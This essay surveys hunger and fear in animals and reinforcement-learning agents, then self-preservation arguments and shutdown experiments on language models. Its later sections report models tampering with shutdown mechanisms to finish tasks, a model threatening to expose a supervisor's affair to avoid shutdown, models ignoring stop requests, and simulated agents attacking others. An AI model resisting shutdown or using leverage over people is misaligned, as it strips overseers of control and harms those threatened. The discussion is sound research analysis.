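In the original theory, the body's state stays the same unless the agent acts, so an agent that reached its target could stop eating forever. Laurencon, Bhargava and colleagues (2024), in *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)*, let the body's resources run down on their own and add two kinds of tiredness, from moving and from going too long without sleep. Their agent has to keep regulating itself for as long as it runs.

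An agent that learns from experience also has to survive while it learns which conditions are dangerous. In one of Keramati and Gutkin's simulations, an agent started 30 units from its target, knowing nothing about the value of any action, and took a million steps of one unit each. It never got more than 40 units from the target. An agent that moves at random usually turns back before it gets far, and each step away from the target makes it less likely to take that step again. Among 100,000 such agents, the furthest any strayed in 1,500 steps was 61 units.

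This works because the harm builds up in small steps that the agent can reverse. A single poisonous berry, by contrast, could kill a healthy agent without warning. The simulation also leaves out death. If 50 units had been fatal, at least one agent would have died while learning.

The theory covers only rewards that correspond to a regulated quantity in the body. Keramati and Gutkin say that extending it to the rewards of company or novelty remains a key challenge, and that animals sometimes sacrifice their own stability for their young. Hunger is therefore one of many kinds of reward function that the reward hypothesis allows. AlphaZero's reward for winning a game has no target level, so the program can never win too often, but the mathematics of return is the same in both cases.

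### The neurons that make mice eat

In mice, hunger depends largely on about a thousand cells at the base of the brain, called AgRP neurons after a protein they produce. Low blood sugar and hormones that signal an empty stomach activate them. *Hunger and Satiety Gauge Reward Sensitivity* (Cassidy and Tong, 2017) reviews experiments in which researchers switch these neurons on. The mice seek food, work harder for it and take more risks to get it. They also pass up water when thirsty and lose interest in other mice. The same small group of cells thus helps signal the need for food, put it ahead of other needs and drive the effort to get it.

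In 2005, Serge Luquet and colleagues engineered mice whose AgRP neurons carried the human receptor for diphtheria toxin, so that an injection of the toxin would kill those cells. According to *The Ghrelin-AgRP Neuron Nexus in Anorexia Nervosa*, adult mice that lost the neurons quickly ate much less and lost weight, but mice that lost them as newborns showed no pronounced change. Several groups confirmed the result in adults, and without help such animals can starve to death even when food is available.

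*Role of Hypothalamic Melanocortin System in Adaptation of Food Intake* reports that ghrelin, a hormone the stomach releases when it is empty, makes ordinary mice eat but didn't do so in mice treated with the toxin two to five days after birth. These mice had still grown up eating well. They had evidently lost the usual mechanism and were using something else, rather than getting by on surviving neurons.

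Such mice weren't entirely normal. Cansell, Denis and colleagues (2012) report in *Arcuate AgRP neurons and the regulation of energy balance* that the mice became obese on ordinary food, because the neurons also affect how the body stores and uses nutrients. The mice also reacted more strongly to novelty and preferred places where they had received cocaine.

Researchers disagree about whether adult mice can compensate for losing these neurons. *Preclinical models for obesity research* concludes that newborns can and adults can't, whereas Cansell and colleagues cite experiments in which adults adapted too. Cassano and colleagues note that in some studies, adult mice ate no less after the loss. The method matters, since killing the cells is much more drastic than suppressing them. In *Agouti‐related peptide neuronal silencing overcomes delayed puberty in neonatally underfed male mice*, a drug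 that suppressed the neurons made mice eat less when food returned, but didn't significantly reduce their body weight.

It is also unclear why the adults starve. AgRP neurons normally restrain a region of the brainstem that relays signals of fullness and sickness from the gut. When the neurons die suddenly, this region becomes overactive. Cansell and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers used a chemical to restore the restraint there, and the mice went on eating. The starving mice may therefore have refused food because they felt sick, not because they lacked hunger. If so, their deaths are weaker evidence that an adult needs the hunger signal than they first appear.

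An adult mouse's brain has developed to rely on its AgRP neurons, whereas a newborn's can still develop to work without them. A brain can therefore depend completely on one mechanism to make the animal eat when it needs food, even though a different arrangement could do the same job. The experiments don't show that a mouse can manage with nothing doing that job, because the mice that survived still ate when they needed to.

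### How hunger affects the response to food

Dopamine, a chemical messenger that brain cells release in response to rewards and signs of reward, seems to be involved in making food worth some effort. Bacharach, Zappetti and colleagues (2026) helped to explain how hunger affects dopamine in *A hypothalamic circuit links hunger to mesolimbic dopamine to drive feeding*. They measured dopamine in the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in motivation, while they switched AgRP neurons on and off.

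Activating AgRP neurons didn't increase dopamine release when a mouse's cage was empty, but it greatly increased the dopamine response when food appeared. It reduced the response to cocaine. The effect also depended on learning, as unfamiliar chocolate pellets produced a modest response on the first day and a much larger one after the mice had tried them. Suppressing the neurons in hungry mice reduced the dopamine response to food. These results are close to what Keramati and Gutkin's theory requires, which is that need increases the value of food that would meet it and reduces the value of other things.

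Bacharach and colleagues then suppressed the dopamine neurons. When they did this only as a mouse approached food, the mouse ate less but approached the food as often as before. Suppressing the neurons for the first five minutes after food appeared also reduced eating over the following half hour, but suppressing them between the tenth and fifteenth minutes had no effect. Dopamine seems to help turn a mouse's interest in food into eating when the mouse encounters it.

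Researchers disagree about how the signal gets from AgRP neurons to dopamine neurons. Cansell and colleagues describe a direct connection through which AgRP neurons inhibit dopamine neurons, as do Cassidy and Tong. Cassidy and Tong suggest that hunger inhibits the reward system until the animal finds food, when the AgRP neurons stop firing and the inhibition ends. Bacharach and colleagues say that adult mice have no direct connection. They trace the effect through another part of the hypothalamus, and find that activating AgRP neurons cuts the rate of inhibitory signals reaching dopamine neurons from 1.32 to 0.62 per second.

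AgRP neurons stop firing before a mouse starts eating, which seems odd if they cause it to eat. *Sustained NPY signaling enables AgRP neurons to drive feeding* suggests that they can do so because they also release neuropeptide Y, whose effects outlast the firing by many minutes. In mice without neuropeptide Y, a burst of artificial stimulation before food arrived no longer led to eating. Yet Cassidy and Tong report that mice born with neither neuropeptide Y nor the AgRP protein eat normally and respond normally to starvation. Here too, the animal as a whole can compensate for the loss of a part that one way of producing hunger depends on.

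### Mice that can eat but don't

The geneticist Richard Palmiter and his colleague Qun-Yong Zhou bred mice that can't make dopamine. According to *Reward circuitry dysfunction in psychiatric and neurodevelopmental disorders and genetic syndromes*, the mice seem normal at birth but eat too little, become less and less active, and die at about three weeks old. L-DOPA, which the body turns into dopamine, keeps them alive. Raising dopamine in one brain region, the striatum, to a tenth of its normal level is enough to restore normal eating.

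These mice can chew and swallow, and they can tell good food from bad. *Mechanisms of Body Weight Fluctuations in Parkinson's Disease* reports that they still clearly prefer sugar water to plain water. Many researchers therefore distinguish "liking" a food from "wanting" it, or being motivated to get it, and hold that only wanting requires dopamine. Cassidy and Tong describe a similar pattern in rats that had lost dopamine in the nucleus accumbens. The rats still took a reward that needed little effort, but chose an easier option when the reward needed more work.

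The mice might instead starve because they can hardly move. Sotnikova, Beaulieu and colleagues (2005), in *Dopamine-Independent Locomotor Actions of Amphetamines in a Novel Acute Mouse Model*, found that a sudden loss of dopamine left mice rigid, trembling and almost motionless. However, *Serotonin and Dopamine Mimic Glucose-Induced Reinforcement in C. elegans* cites work in which restoring dopamine production mainly in the lower part of the striatum brought back eating without improving movement.

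One experiment contradicts the usual account more directly. In *Light/dark phase-dependent spontaneous activity is maintained in dopamine-deficient mice*, mice that had gone 72 hours without L-DOPA started eating about as often as ordinary mice and spent about as long eating, but took in less food. The experimenters concluded that the mice hadn't lost their motivation to eat. They had to provide a soft gel because the mice had trouble with hard pellets, so clumsy eating may explain part of the shortfall. The description "can eat but don't" is therefore too simple, though it fits the main finding that an animal can starve while still able to recognise and enjoy food.

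This suggests that a goal-pursuer needs more than a ranking of outcomes, because something must also turn the ranking into action. In the trolley controller, a single multiplication converts the distance from the mark into the size of the push. In the mouse, dopamine plays part of this role.

People sometimes meet a bodily need by reasoning. A patient who has lost all appetite during chemotherapy may set an alarm and eat because her doctor told her to. Her final goal is to recover, and eating is an instrumental goal that she works out from what she knows. A mouse probably can't do this. An agent that can may not strictly need a drive for each bodily need, but drives are still useful because they work even when the agent forgets to plan.

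### Damasio's somatic markers

The neurologist Antonio Damasio thinks reasoning depends on feelings from the body. He developed this view by studying patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area low in the middle of the frontal lobes. Many had normal intelligence and memory but made disastrous decisions about money, work and relationships. In his book *Descartes' Error* (1994), Damasio describes offering one patient two dates for his next appointment. The man spent nearly half an hour listing reasons for and against each, then accepted at once when Damasio picked one for him.

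Damasio's explanation is the somatic marker hypothesis. When a choice turns out badly, the body reacts, perhaps with a racing heart or a knot in the stomach. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex learns to associate that kind of choice with the reaction. When a similar option comes up later, it brings back part of the reaction, and the unpleasant feeling marks the option as bad before any detailed reasoning begins. The person can then reason about the few options that remain. Damasio also allows for a shortcut, the "as-if body loop", in which the brain imitates the bodily signal without the body reacting.

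The same patient's case shows that these reactions also have drawbacks. The day before he discussed those dates, he drove to see Damasio on icy roads. The driver ahead of him braked in panic and skidded, but the patient stayed calm, steered gently over the same patch and arrived safely.

### The Iowa Gambling Task

Antoine Bechara, Damasio and colleagues tested the hypothesis with a card game. A player starts with a loan of $2,000 in play money and turns over 100 cards, one at a time, from any of four decks. Every card wins the player money, but some also carry a penalty. The player has to learn which decks are worth choosing.

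| Deck | Win on each card | Losses in every ten cards | Net result of ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | Five, totalling $1,250 | −$250 |
| B | $100 | One of $1,250 | −$250 |
| C | $50 | Five, totalling $250 | +$250 |
| D | $50 | One of $250 | +$250 |

Healthy players usually try all the decks, favour A and B at first because the wins are larger, and gradually move to C and D. In the original 1994 study, patients with ventromedial damage kept returning to A and B.

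A second study, in 1997, compared ten healthy people with six patients. The experimenters measured how much the players sweated and regularly stopped the game to ask what they thought was going on. After a few losses, the healthy players began to sweat more just before choosing from a bad deck. At card 20, none could say which decks were bad, and they reported a hunch only around card 50. The patients never developed the anticipatory sweating. Three eventually worked out which decks were bad but still chose from them. Bechara and colleagues concluded that bodily signals guide good choices before conscious knowledge does, and that knowledge without such signals may not be enough.

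Tiago Maia and James McClelland repeated the game in 2004 with more detailed questions. Their players nearly always knew which decks were better by the time they chose well, and often earlier. The questions in the 1997 study were so general that players could have known a good deal without mentioning it. An unconscious bodily signal is therefore not needed to explain why healthy players improve.

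Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah found another explanation for the patients' difficulty. In the original order of the cards, players win several times from decks A and B before the large losses appear, so they learn to like those decks and then have to change their minds. When Fellows and Farah moved some of the losses to the start, patients with ventromedial damage played as well as healthy people. The patients may have trouble reversing what they have learned rather than sensing danger.

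Pure autonomic failure is a disease that destroys the nerves controlling sweating, heart rate and blood pressure, so patients lack most of the reactions that Damasio describes. In a 2004 study, Helen Heims and colleagues found that these patients did at least as well as healthy players. People with spinal cord injuries, who have lost much of the feeling in their bodies, have also played normally.

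In their reply to Maia and McClelland, Bechara and colleagues say that the hypothesis never required the signals to be unconscious. They also return to the patients who knew which decks were bad and chose them anyway. This is their best evidence, because Maia and McClelland's explanation doesn't cover people whose knowledge fails to guide their choices. As for the patients with bodily impairments, the vagus nerve bypasses the spinal cord, and the as-if loop doesn't need the body at all. Those who became ill as adults also had decades to build such loops.

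These replies preserve the hypothesis but weaken its claim about the body. If a signal inside the brain can replace a bodily reaction, then a person doesn't need the reaction itself when making a decision. The hypothesis might still be right that people first learned the values of things through their bodies. The patients seem to have lost a quick, up-to-date sense of how good each option is, with enough influence to settle the choice.

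A program can learn to value options without a body. Suppose a simple learner estimates each deck's value, starting at zero, and moves the estimate a tenth of the way toward each result. Deck B pays $100 on each of its first eight cards, so its estimate rises to 57. The ninth card pays $100 but costs $1,250, a net loss of $1,150. The estimate drops to −64, and the learner switches to another deck. AlphaZero's learned estimates serve a purpose closer to the one Damasio proposed, because they let it spend little time on chess positions that look bad. An agent with many options and little time may well need such fast valuation, but the gambling task provides no good evidence that the valuation has to be a bodily feeling.

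### Whether the feeling adds anything

This leaves open whether hunger has to feel like anything. On one view, the feeling adds nothing to hunger's function. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agents register a deficit, weigh it against other needs and act to correct it, and we can explain this without supposing that they feel hungry. If the drive and its effects on behaviour fully explain why an animal eats, the feeling isn't needed in the explanation.

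The opposite answer is that bodily drives guide behavior through feeling. Hunger, cold and tiredness have little in common physically, yet a person can compare how bad they are and deal with the worst first. The physiologist Michel Cabanac argued that pleasure and displeasure provide the common scale. The neuropsychologist Mark Solms adds that feeling matters most when no reflex or habit applies, because an animal then has to sense whether its latest attempt is making things better or worse. The unpleasantness of hunger also makes it harder to ignore than a reading on a gauge.

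Experiments on mice fit this second answer but don't prove it. Cassidy and Tong report that mice avoid the side of a chamber where researchers activate their AgRP neurons. Bacharach and colleagues take this to mean that hunger is unpleasant in itself and also makes food more rewarding. But avoidance shows only that the state has a negative value for the mouse. A simulated agent would also learn to avoid places where its drive increased.

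Human cases don't separate the feeling from the function either. In 1953, surgeons removed parts of both temporal lobes from Henry Molaison, the amnesic patient known as H.M. He later rated his hunger at about 50 out of 100 both before and after a meal. When researchers served him a second dinner a minute after the first, he ate most of it. He may have regulated his eating badly because he lacked the feeling, but he had also forgotten the first dinner, and the surgery may have damaged the signals that the feeling normally reflects.

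A philosopher who identifies feelings with what they do would say that a system feels hungry if one of its states does everything hunger does in a person, including grabbing attention and spoiling the enjoyment of other things. A philosopher who thinks feeling is something more than this would say that the same system might feel nothing. On either view, an engineer building a foraging robot would have to give it the same signals, priorities and effort, but the two philosophers would disagree about whether it was wrong to let the robot's battery run low.

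## Fear of death and self-preservation

A mouse that has starved can't be revived the way a robot with a flat battery can be recharged. Death ends everything an animal is trying to do, and most animals go to great lengths to avoid it. It is hard to discuss whether any capable goal-directed system would do the same, because "fear of death" can refer to an emotion or to either of two different kinds of goal.

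Fear is an emotion, wanting to go on living is a final goal, and keeping oneself safe in order to do something else is an instrumental goal. A mountain guide can have all three. She feels a jolt of fear when her foot slips, she would want to go on living even if she never climbed again, and she checks her rope because two clients need her to get them down. Each can also occur alone. A passenger can be terrified on a plane he knows to be safe, and a bomb-disposal robot can back away from a fire just so that it can finish its job.

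### Death as an absorbing state

If death is an absorbing state, an agent that dies earns nothing more, so we can calculate what survival is worth to it. Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 at every step, has a discount factor γ of 0.99, and has a 99% chance of surviving each step. Its return V is the reward it gets now plus the discounted value of carrying on, multiplied by its chance of being there to carry on:

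V = 1 + 0.99 × 0.99 × V

This gives V = 1 / (1 − 0.9801), or about 50. An agent that could not die would get 100.

Now suppose the agent can spend a tenth of its time on upkeep, such as oiling its joints. This cuts its reward to 0.9 per step but raises its chance of surviving each step to 99.9%. Its return becomes 0.9 / (1 − 0.99 × 0.999), or about 82, so the best policy includes upkeep. The same upkeep would be worth doing even if it took 44% of the agent's time.

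The agent's score doesn't include survival, and nothing in the calculation represents fear. The agent maintains itself because it scores nothing once it stops running, but only if future scores are weighted heavily enough. With a discount factor (γ) of 0.9, working without upkeep returns 9.2 and working with it returns 8.9, so the best policy is to skip upkeep and wear out.

### When every reward is negative

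If the same agent receives −1 at every step instead of 1, carrying on is worth about −50 and dying is worth 0. The best policy is to die as soon as possible, because upkeep would only prolong the losses.

This is surprising because adding the same amount to every reward usually doesn't change which policy is best. If an agent runs for ever, subtracting 2 from each reward lowers the value of every policy equally. Here, subtracting 2 reverses what the agent should do, because the value of death stays at 0. If the dead state also gave −2 at every step, dying would be worth −200 and carrying on about −150, so the agent would again have a reason to look after itself.

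Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, found the same reversal in AIXI, an ideal agent that considers every environment a program could generate. Some of those programs stop producing output, so the probabilities of all possible next observations can add up to less than 1. They interpret the shortfall as the agent's chance of dying. If the probabilities add up to 0.99, for example, the chance of death at that step is 1%. They prove that an agent maximising its return behaves exactly as if the missing probability led to a state it can never leave, where the reward is always 0. An agent can therefore take death into account without explicitly representing it.

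Martin and colleagues' theorems about seeking and avoiding death concern a version of AIXI that already knows its environment. If no reward is negative, the agent avoids certain death whenever another action is worth more than 0. If every reward is negative, it chooses certain death whenever it can. They tentatively suggest that designers could use negative rewards as a safeguard, by building an agent that would destroy itself once competent enough to do so. They acknowledge that such an agent would be dangerous in other ways.

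### What an agent can learn from surviving

Suppose AIXI starts by giving equal weight to a safe world and a world that has a 1% chance of killing it at each step. Each step it survives is slight evidence that it is in the safe world. After 500 steps, the odds are about 150 to 1 in favour of safety, even if it is actually in the dangerous world. The agent can't correct this mistake, because the only event that would reveal it is its own death, which it can't learn from.

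Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of the chance of death, given the actions it actually takes, tends towards zero whether or not the danger is real. An agent that believes it can't die gives up upkeep, because it values working full-time at 100 and working with upkeep at 90. If its real chance of surviving each step is the 99% assumed earlier, this choice lowers its return from 82 to 50.

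Dangers the agent always avoids are an exception. If it always stops at the edge of a cliff, it never gets evidence against the belief that the fall would kill it.

Inborn fear is useful because an animal cannot learn from a danger that kills it. Natural selection has favoured mice that avoid predators, for example. An agent that can die needs some source of information about fatal dangers besides its own experience, and fear is one way for a species to pass that information on. A machine could get it from its designers, from records of how similar machines failed, or from a model of its own parts.

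### Choosing what an ending is worth

In standard AIXI, death is always worth 0. Wyeth and Hutter's generalised version ranks whole histories instead of adding up rewards, and lets a designer choose the value of histories that end. They impose a continuity condition, which roughly means that events in the very distant future must make almost no difference to a history's value.

In one of their examples, an agent can safely get a reward of 1 at each step, or try for 2 with a 50% chance that everything ends before it gets the reward. Rewards at the first step are weighted by 1/2, those at the second by 1/4, and so on. Always playing safe is worth 1, and always taking the risk is worth 2/3. Suppose the designer also counts an ending as worth 2 at the step where it happens. This adds 2/3 to the value of always taking the risk, for a total of 4/3, so the agent should now risk its existence even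 though its intelligence and surroundings are unchanged.

Wyeth and Hutter also know of no strong argument that missing probability should mean death. A hypothesis that stops making predictions hasn't predicted that the agent will die, so the gap may only represent ignorance. One cautious way to handle ignorance is to assume the lowest possible rewards from then on. If the lowest possible reward is 0, this gives the same result as treating the gap as death. In the example the lowest reward is 1, so always taking the risk is again worth 4/3, and the agent should take it. AIXI's apparent attitude to death therefore depends partly on how people interpret a gap in its predictions.

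### An agent with nothing left to do

All the agents so far receive a reward at every step. Suppose instead that a delivery robot receives a single reward of 10 for delivering a parcel, and that the journey takes ten steps. With the original discount and risk, going straight there is worth 8.2. If maintenance adds an eleventh step but raises the robot's chance of surviving each step to 99.9%, the journey is worth 8.9, so the robot should still do the maintenance.

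A robot rewarded only for delivering one parcel gets no further reward after the delivery, whether it is running or in pieces. From then on it gains nothing by surviving, and if upkeep carries any penalty, it does better to neglect itself.

Doubt about whether it has succeeded can restore the robot's motive to keep running. If the robot thinks there is a 1% chance that it went to the wrong house, staying in operation to check and correct the mistake is worth up to 0.1. That is very little, but a robot with no other goals would have no reason to stop unless it received a small penalty for every step it kept running.

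### The instrumental convergence argument

Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that capable AI systems would tend to protect themselves unless their designers prevented it. Nick Bostrom generalized the argument in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He held that a wide range of intelligent agents would pursue certain instrumental goals, including self-preservation, because those goals help with so many final goals. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot whose only job is to fetch coffee. The robot can't fetch the coffee if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to stop them, even though nobody gave it a survival instinct.

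Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, sets the argument out as a premise and two inferences:

- For a wide range of final goals and situations, preserving itself makes an agent more likely to achieve its goal.
- Agents with a wide range of final goals are therefore likely to try to preserve themselves.
- These agents are therefore likely to avoid shutdown.

Whether the premise is true depends partly on what one compares self-preservation with. Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that if promoting a goal means making it more likely to be achieved, an action can promote a goal only compared with another action. Having a million dollars helps someone buy a stick of gum if they would otherwise have nothing, but not if they would otherwise have one dollar.

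Sharadin disputes the claim that almost any superintelligent agent would have a reason to acquire extreme resources, but his test also applies to survival. Suppose the coffee robot could disable its off switch before it sets out. This is clearly better than being switched off, but it is better than simply going for the coffee only if somebody is likely to press the switch. If there is one chance in a thousand that somebody will, and one chance in a hundred that tampering breaks the robot, then tampering lowers the chance of getting coffee from 99.9% to 99%. Sharadin similarly argues that having more money may be useful even when trying to get more is not.

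The objection is weaker for survival than for resources. An agent that wants money can settle for a moderate amount, but a robot that someone is about to switch off has no middle option, because in five minutes it will either be running or not. If it has unfinished work, it has a reason to stay on.

Inferring that an agent will probably act on a reason to preserve itself assumes that nothing else is at stake. Thorstad points out that an agent may have many final goals, and that self-preservation can serve one while damaging another. A coffee-fetching robot that also cares about doing what people ask works against that second goal if it resists them. Its choice depends on how much weight each goal has, which the argument doesn't specify.

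Thorstad mainly argues against a much stronger conclusion. People who expect AI to cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, sometimes argue that it would be difficult to build a competent agent that lets people switch it off when it is about to cause one. Thorstad replies that such a catastrophe would also ruin many of the goals an agent might have, so the argument depends on further assumptions about what the agent cares about. This seems a fair criticism, but it doesn't refute the modest claim, which the upkeep calculation supports, that an agent with work left to do has some reason to keep running.

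### Theorems about avoiding shutdown

*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner et al., 2021) counts the reward functions for which avoiding shutdown is the best policy. Suppose an agent can either switch itself off or go to one of three rooms and stay there. If it hardly discounts the future, its total reward depends almost entirely on where it ends up. Among all the ways to assign four different rewards to the three rooms and the off state, being off gets the highest reward in a quarter, so avoiding shutdown is best in the other three quarters. With 99 rooms, avoiding shutdown would be best in 99% of the assignments.

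Real agents don't get their goals at random, so Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar extended the approach to trained agents in 2023. According to Thorstad, they assume that training settles how the agent behaves in the situations it has met, and that every reward function compatible with that behaviour is equally likely. They then put the agent in a new situation where it can shut down. For any reward function that favours shutdown, they can make another by swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state the agent can keep returning to. If the agent discounts the future only slightly, the new function favours staying on. The more such states there are, the more reward functions favouring staying on can be made this way.

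Thorstad objects to treating all these reward functions as equally likely. On that assumption, someone who had learned not to steal goats or garden snakes would still be at least as likely to steal an unattended albino snake as to leave it alone. But people apply what they have learned to new cases, and trained networks often do too. The objection is good, but generalisation can also lead an agent to resist shutdown. An agent that has learned to get round every obstacle to finishing a job may treat a person reaching for the off switch as another obstacle.

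Elliott Thornley's 2024 theorem starts from the agent's preferences instead. The agent can leave a shutdown button alone, make a press less likely, or make it more likely. Thornley proves from six assumptions that the agent will reliably prevent the press if it prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed, and will try to get the button pressed if it prefers the opposite. This matches the behaviour of the agents that earned 1 and −1 at every step.

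Thornley assumes that the agent doesn't care whether it has tampered with the button, apart from the consequences. Thorstad thinks an agent that respects people's wishes would care once somebody had asked it to stop. He adds that the request is evidence that carrying on may do harm. Suppose the coffee robot values a delivery at 10 and scalding a child at −1,000, and normally thinks the chance of scalding anyone is 1 in 10,000. If somebody shouts at it to stop, it may raise that chance to 5%. Carrying on then has an expected value of about −40, so it should stop. This reply works only if the robot gives weight to the harm, because a robot that cares about nothing but coffee would learn just that somebody may be about to switch it off.

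Engineers can also try to remove the preference for a longer life. Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained agents to collect coins in small grid worlds, where stepping on a button made the game last longer. As Thorstad describes it, the agents learned to collect nearly as many coins as possible in whatever time they had, while choosing more or less at random whether to extend the game. But if a short game offers 1 coin and a long game offers 100, an agent that chooses between them at random averages about 50. Thorstad considers this too large a loss if the danger is smaller than people think.

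### Whether AI systems want anything

Drexler (2025) argues in *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* that people's intuitions about intelligence come from evolved minds, the only kind they had known, and that AI is different. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry cites Drexler and suggests that the word "goal" has two meanings. An evolved creature's goals are drives that it has in every context, tied to a sense of self and a deep impulse to survive, while a digital system's goals are narrow targets that depend on the context. Boudry writes that a language model will sit there forever if nobody asks it anything.

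Natural selection favoured animals that stayed alive long enough to breed, whereas training favours whatever scores well on the training tasks. This difference is a good reason not to assume that machines value survival for itself. It is a weaker reply to the instrumental argument, which does not assume a drive to survive. The coffee robot has no such drive, and resists being switched off only because it could not then fetch the coffee. Under the instrumental argument, an idle language model has no reason to protect itself, because it has no task to finish. The same is true of the delivery robot after it has delivered its parcel.

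The essay *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting* defends the opposite view. In the discussion of it, one person objects that they can plan how to destroy the world without wanting to destroy it. The reply is that the question was whether anyone can do this without wanting anything at all. That seems right, since even someone who draws up a plan they will never use wants something, perhaps to win an argument. But an agent that wants to finish a long task may want to survive only to finish it. Someone in the discussion also concedes that language models don't seem to have preferences that stay coherent over time, unless they are given a prompt or software designed to produce them.

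### A woman without amygdalae

The best-known human evidence about life without fear comes from S.M., a woman with Urbach-Wiethe disease. This rare genetic condition destroyed both of her amygdalae, small structures deep in the temporal lobes. Her intelligence is normal, and she has raised three children.

In 2011 Justin Feinstein and colleagues described taking her to an exotic pet shop and a haunted house, and showing her frightening films. She reported little or no fear in any of these situations. She had always said she hated snakes, yet she held one for several minutes and kept asking to touch larger and more dangerous ones. In the haunted house she led the way and frightened one of the actors by poking him.

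She has often been in danger. A man once held a knife to her throat in a park, and she walked through the same park the next day. Someone else threatened her with a gun, and she nearly died in an incident of domestic violence. These events suggest that fear would have helped protect her, but they can't show how much, because she lived in a poor area with a lot of crime, where some of these attacks might have happened to anyone.

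Two years later, Feinstein and colleagues asked S.M. and two other women with similar brain damage to inhale air containing 35% carbon dioxide, which briefly causes a feeling of suffocation. All three panicked, as did three of twelve healthy people. S.M. gestured frantically at the mask and called for help. The brain can therefore produce intense fear without the amygdala. S.M. seems to still feel fear triggered by changes inside her body, though not by threats she sees or hears.

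Even this may overstate her loss. She had great difficulty recognising fear in photographs of faces, but in a 2005 experiment she did as well as healthy people when the experimenters told her to look at the eyes. So part of her problem may be that she doesn't pay attention to signs of danger. She also remembers being afraid as a child, before the disease had done all its damage, so she may have learned something about danger from fear itself.

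S.M.'s case shows that a person can plan, raise a family and know that snakes bite without being afraid of most dangers. Losing that fear did not make her indifferent to being alive. But her case can't show whether she values her life for itself or for her children and plans, because either would give her a reason to protect it.

### Language models facing shutdown

Experiments on language models can vary the goal while keeping the threat the same, which is hard to do with people. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports more than 100,000 trials in which thirteen models had a simple task and faced a shutdown before they could finish it. Several models sometimes interfered with the shutdown mechanism to complete the task. In some settings they did so up to 97% of the time, despite an explicit instruction not to.

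The rates of resistance depended heavily on how the instructions were worded. By Thorstad's account, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of trials when nobody had told them to allow it. A request to allow it reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that the shutdown took priority over every other instruction reduced its rate to 2%. Schlatter and colleagues were surprised to find that models also obeyed less often when the instruction was in the system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a user's message).

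Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* offers the simpler explanation that the models had instructions both to solve a set of problems and to accept a shutdown that would keep them from finishing, and couldn't tell which mattered more. The researchers ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times in each version of a similar experiment and counted anything other than immediate compliance as a failure.

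| Situation | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| Shutdown announced during the task, with no earlier warning | 7% |
| Instructions warn of a shutdown and say to allow it | 84% |
| Instructions say that shutdown takes priority | 100% |
| The same, and the model will also be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Shutdown comes only after the task is finished | 100% |

Two OpenAI models also complied every time in the last three situations. When Gemini failed to comply after a warning, its written reasoning nearly always included the question of whether the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. The researchers conclude that the experiment is little evidence of a survival drive, though they do not rule out a mild preference for staying on.

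Critics commenting on the post reply that instrumental convergence predicts that a model will resist shutdown to finish a task. They think a clear instruction outweighs this reasoning in current models but doesn't remove it, and that nobody can write an instruction against every harmful means to an end. A defender of the study answers that resisting shutdown to finish the current task is different from a general tendency toward self-preservation learned in training, and that the first is enough to explain the results.

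The last row of the table is the best evidence on whether the models treat survival as an end or only as a means to finishing their task. A model that valued survival for its own sake would still have a reason to avoid shutdown after finishing its task, but a model that stayed on only to finish would not. The models behaved like the second kind, as the delivery robot would after its delivery. This doesn't rule out a weak final goal of surviving, because obedience may have overridden it or the models may have realised that nothing was really threatening them.

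Imitation is harder to rule out in other experiments. In 2025 Aengus Lynch and colleagues gave Anthropic's Claude 4 access to fictional emails, which revealed that a supervisor planned to shut it down that afternoon and was having an affair. The model threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. This looks like self-preservation, but a thriller would continue the same way, and language models learn from many stories. The experiment can't distinguish a system that is trying to stay in operation from one that is continuing a familiar story, though the supervisor would face the same threat in either case.

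Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, used newer models and less dramatic situations. They inserted requests to stop into recordings of 150 programming jobs, divided into three sets, and gave the models a way to check that a request came from the authorised operator. In 63,000 tests, the seven models failed to comply in 0.8%, 3.6% and 1.4% of cases on the three sets. The highest rate for any model on any set was 11.7%. When the models could not check a request, the highest rate was 47.5%.

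Some of this caution was reasonable. Biyani and colleagues also hid forged requests to stop in files that the models read, when the models had no way to verify them. One of the most compliant models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, stopped for 26 of the 32 forgeries. On one set of jobs, models most often said they didn't stop because the request looked suspicious, and on another, because the task came first. Biyani and colleagues don't treat these stated reasons as proof of a motive. On two of the three sets, most failures consisted of the model carrying on with its work, which isn't necessarily an attempt to protect itself.

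Models complied most often when the request said that someone had cancelled the task. One would expect this if they stayed on only to finish their work, because a cancelled task leaves nothing to finish. One would also expect it if they were simply following instructions, because cancelling the task removes the conflict between those instructions. All the goals in these tests came from the prompt, so the results can't show what a model would do for a goal it had acquired in training.

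### Survival without an assigned task

Atsushi Masumori and Takashi Ikegami (2025) looked for survival behaviour in language models that had not been told to survive. The models controlled agents in a simulation based on Sugarscape, a well-known simulation in which creatures gather food from a grid. The agents used energy and died when it ran out. They could gather food, share it, reproduce or attack each other. When food was extremely scarce, agents run by some of the strongest models attacked others more than 80% of the time.

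These agents had no other task to finish, so the result looks more like survival pursued for its own sake than the shutdown experiments do. But the models had learned from text by people, nearly all of whom treat starvation as something to avoid, so they could have been playing the part of a hungry creature. Experimenters could test this by keeping the rules but replacing the familiar words, so that "energy" became an arbitrary quantity and "death" became a move to another list. If the attacks stopped, the models had probably been responding to the words' usual meanings in human writing.

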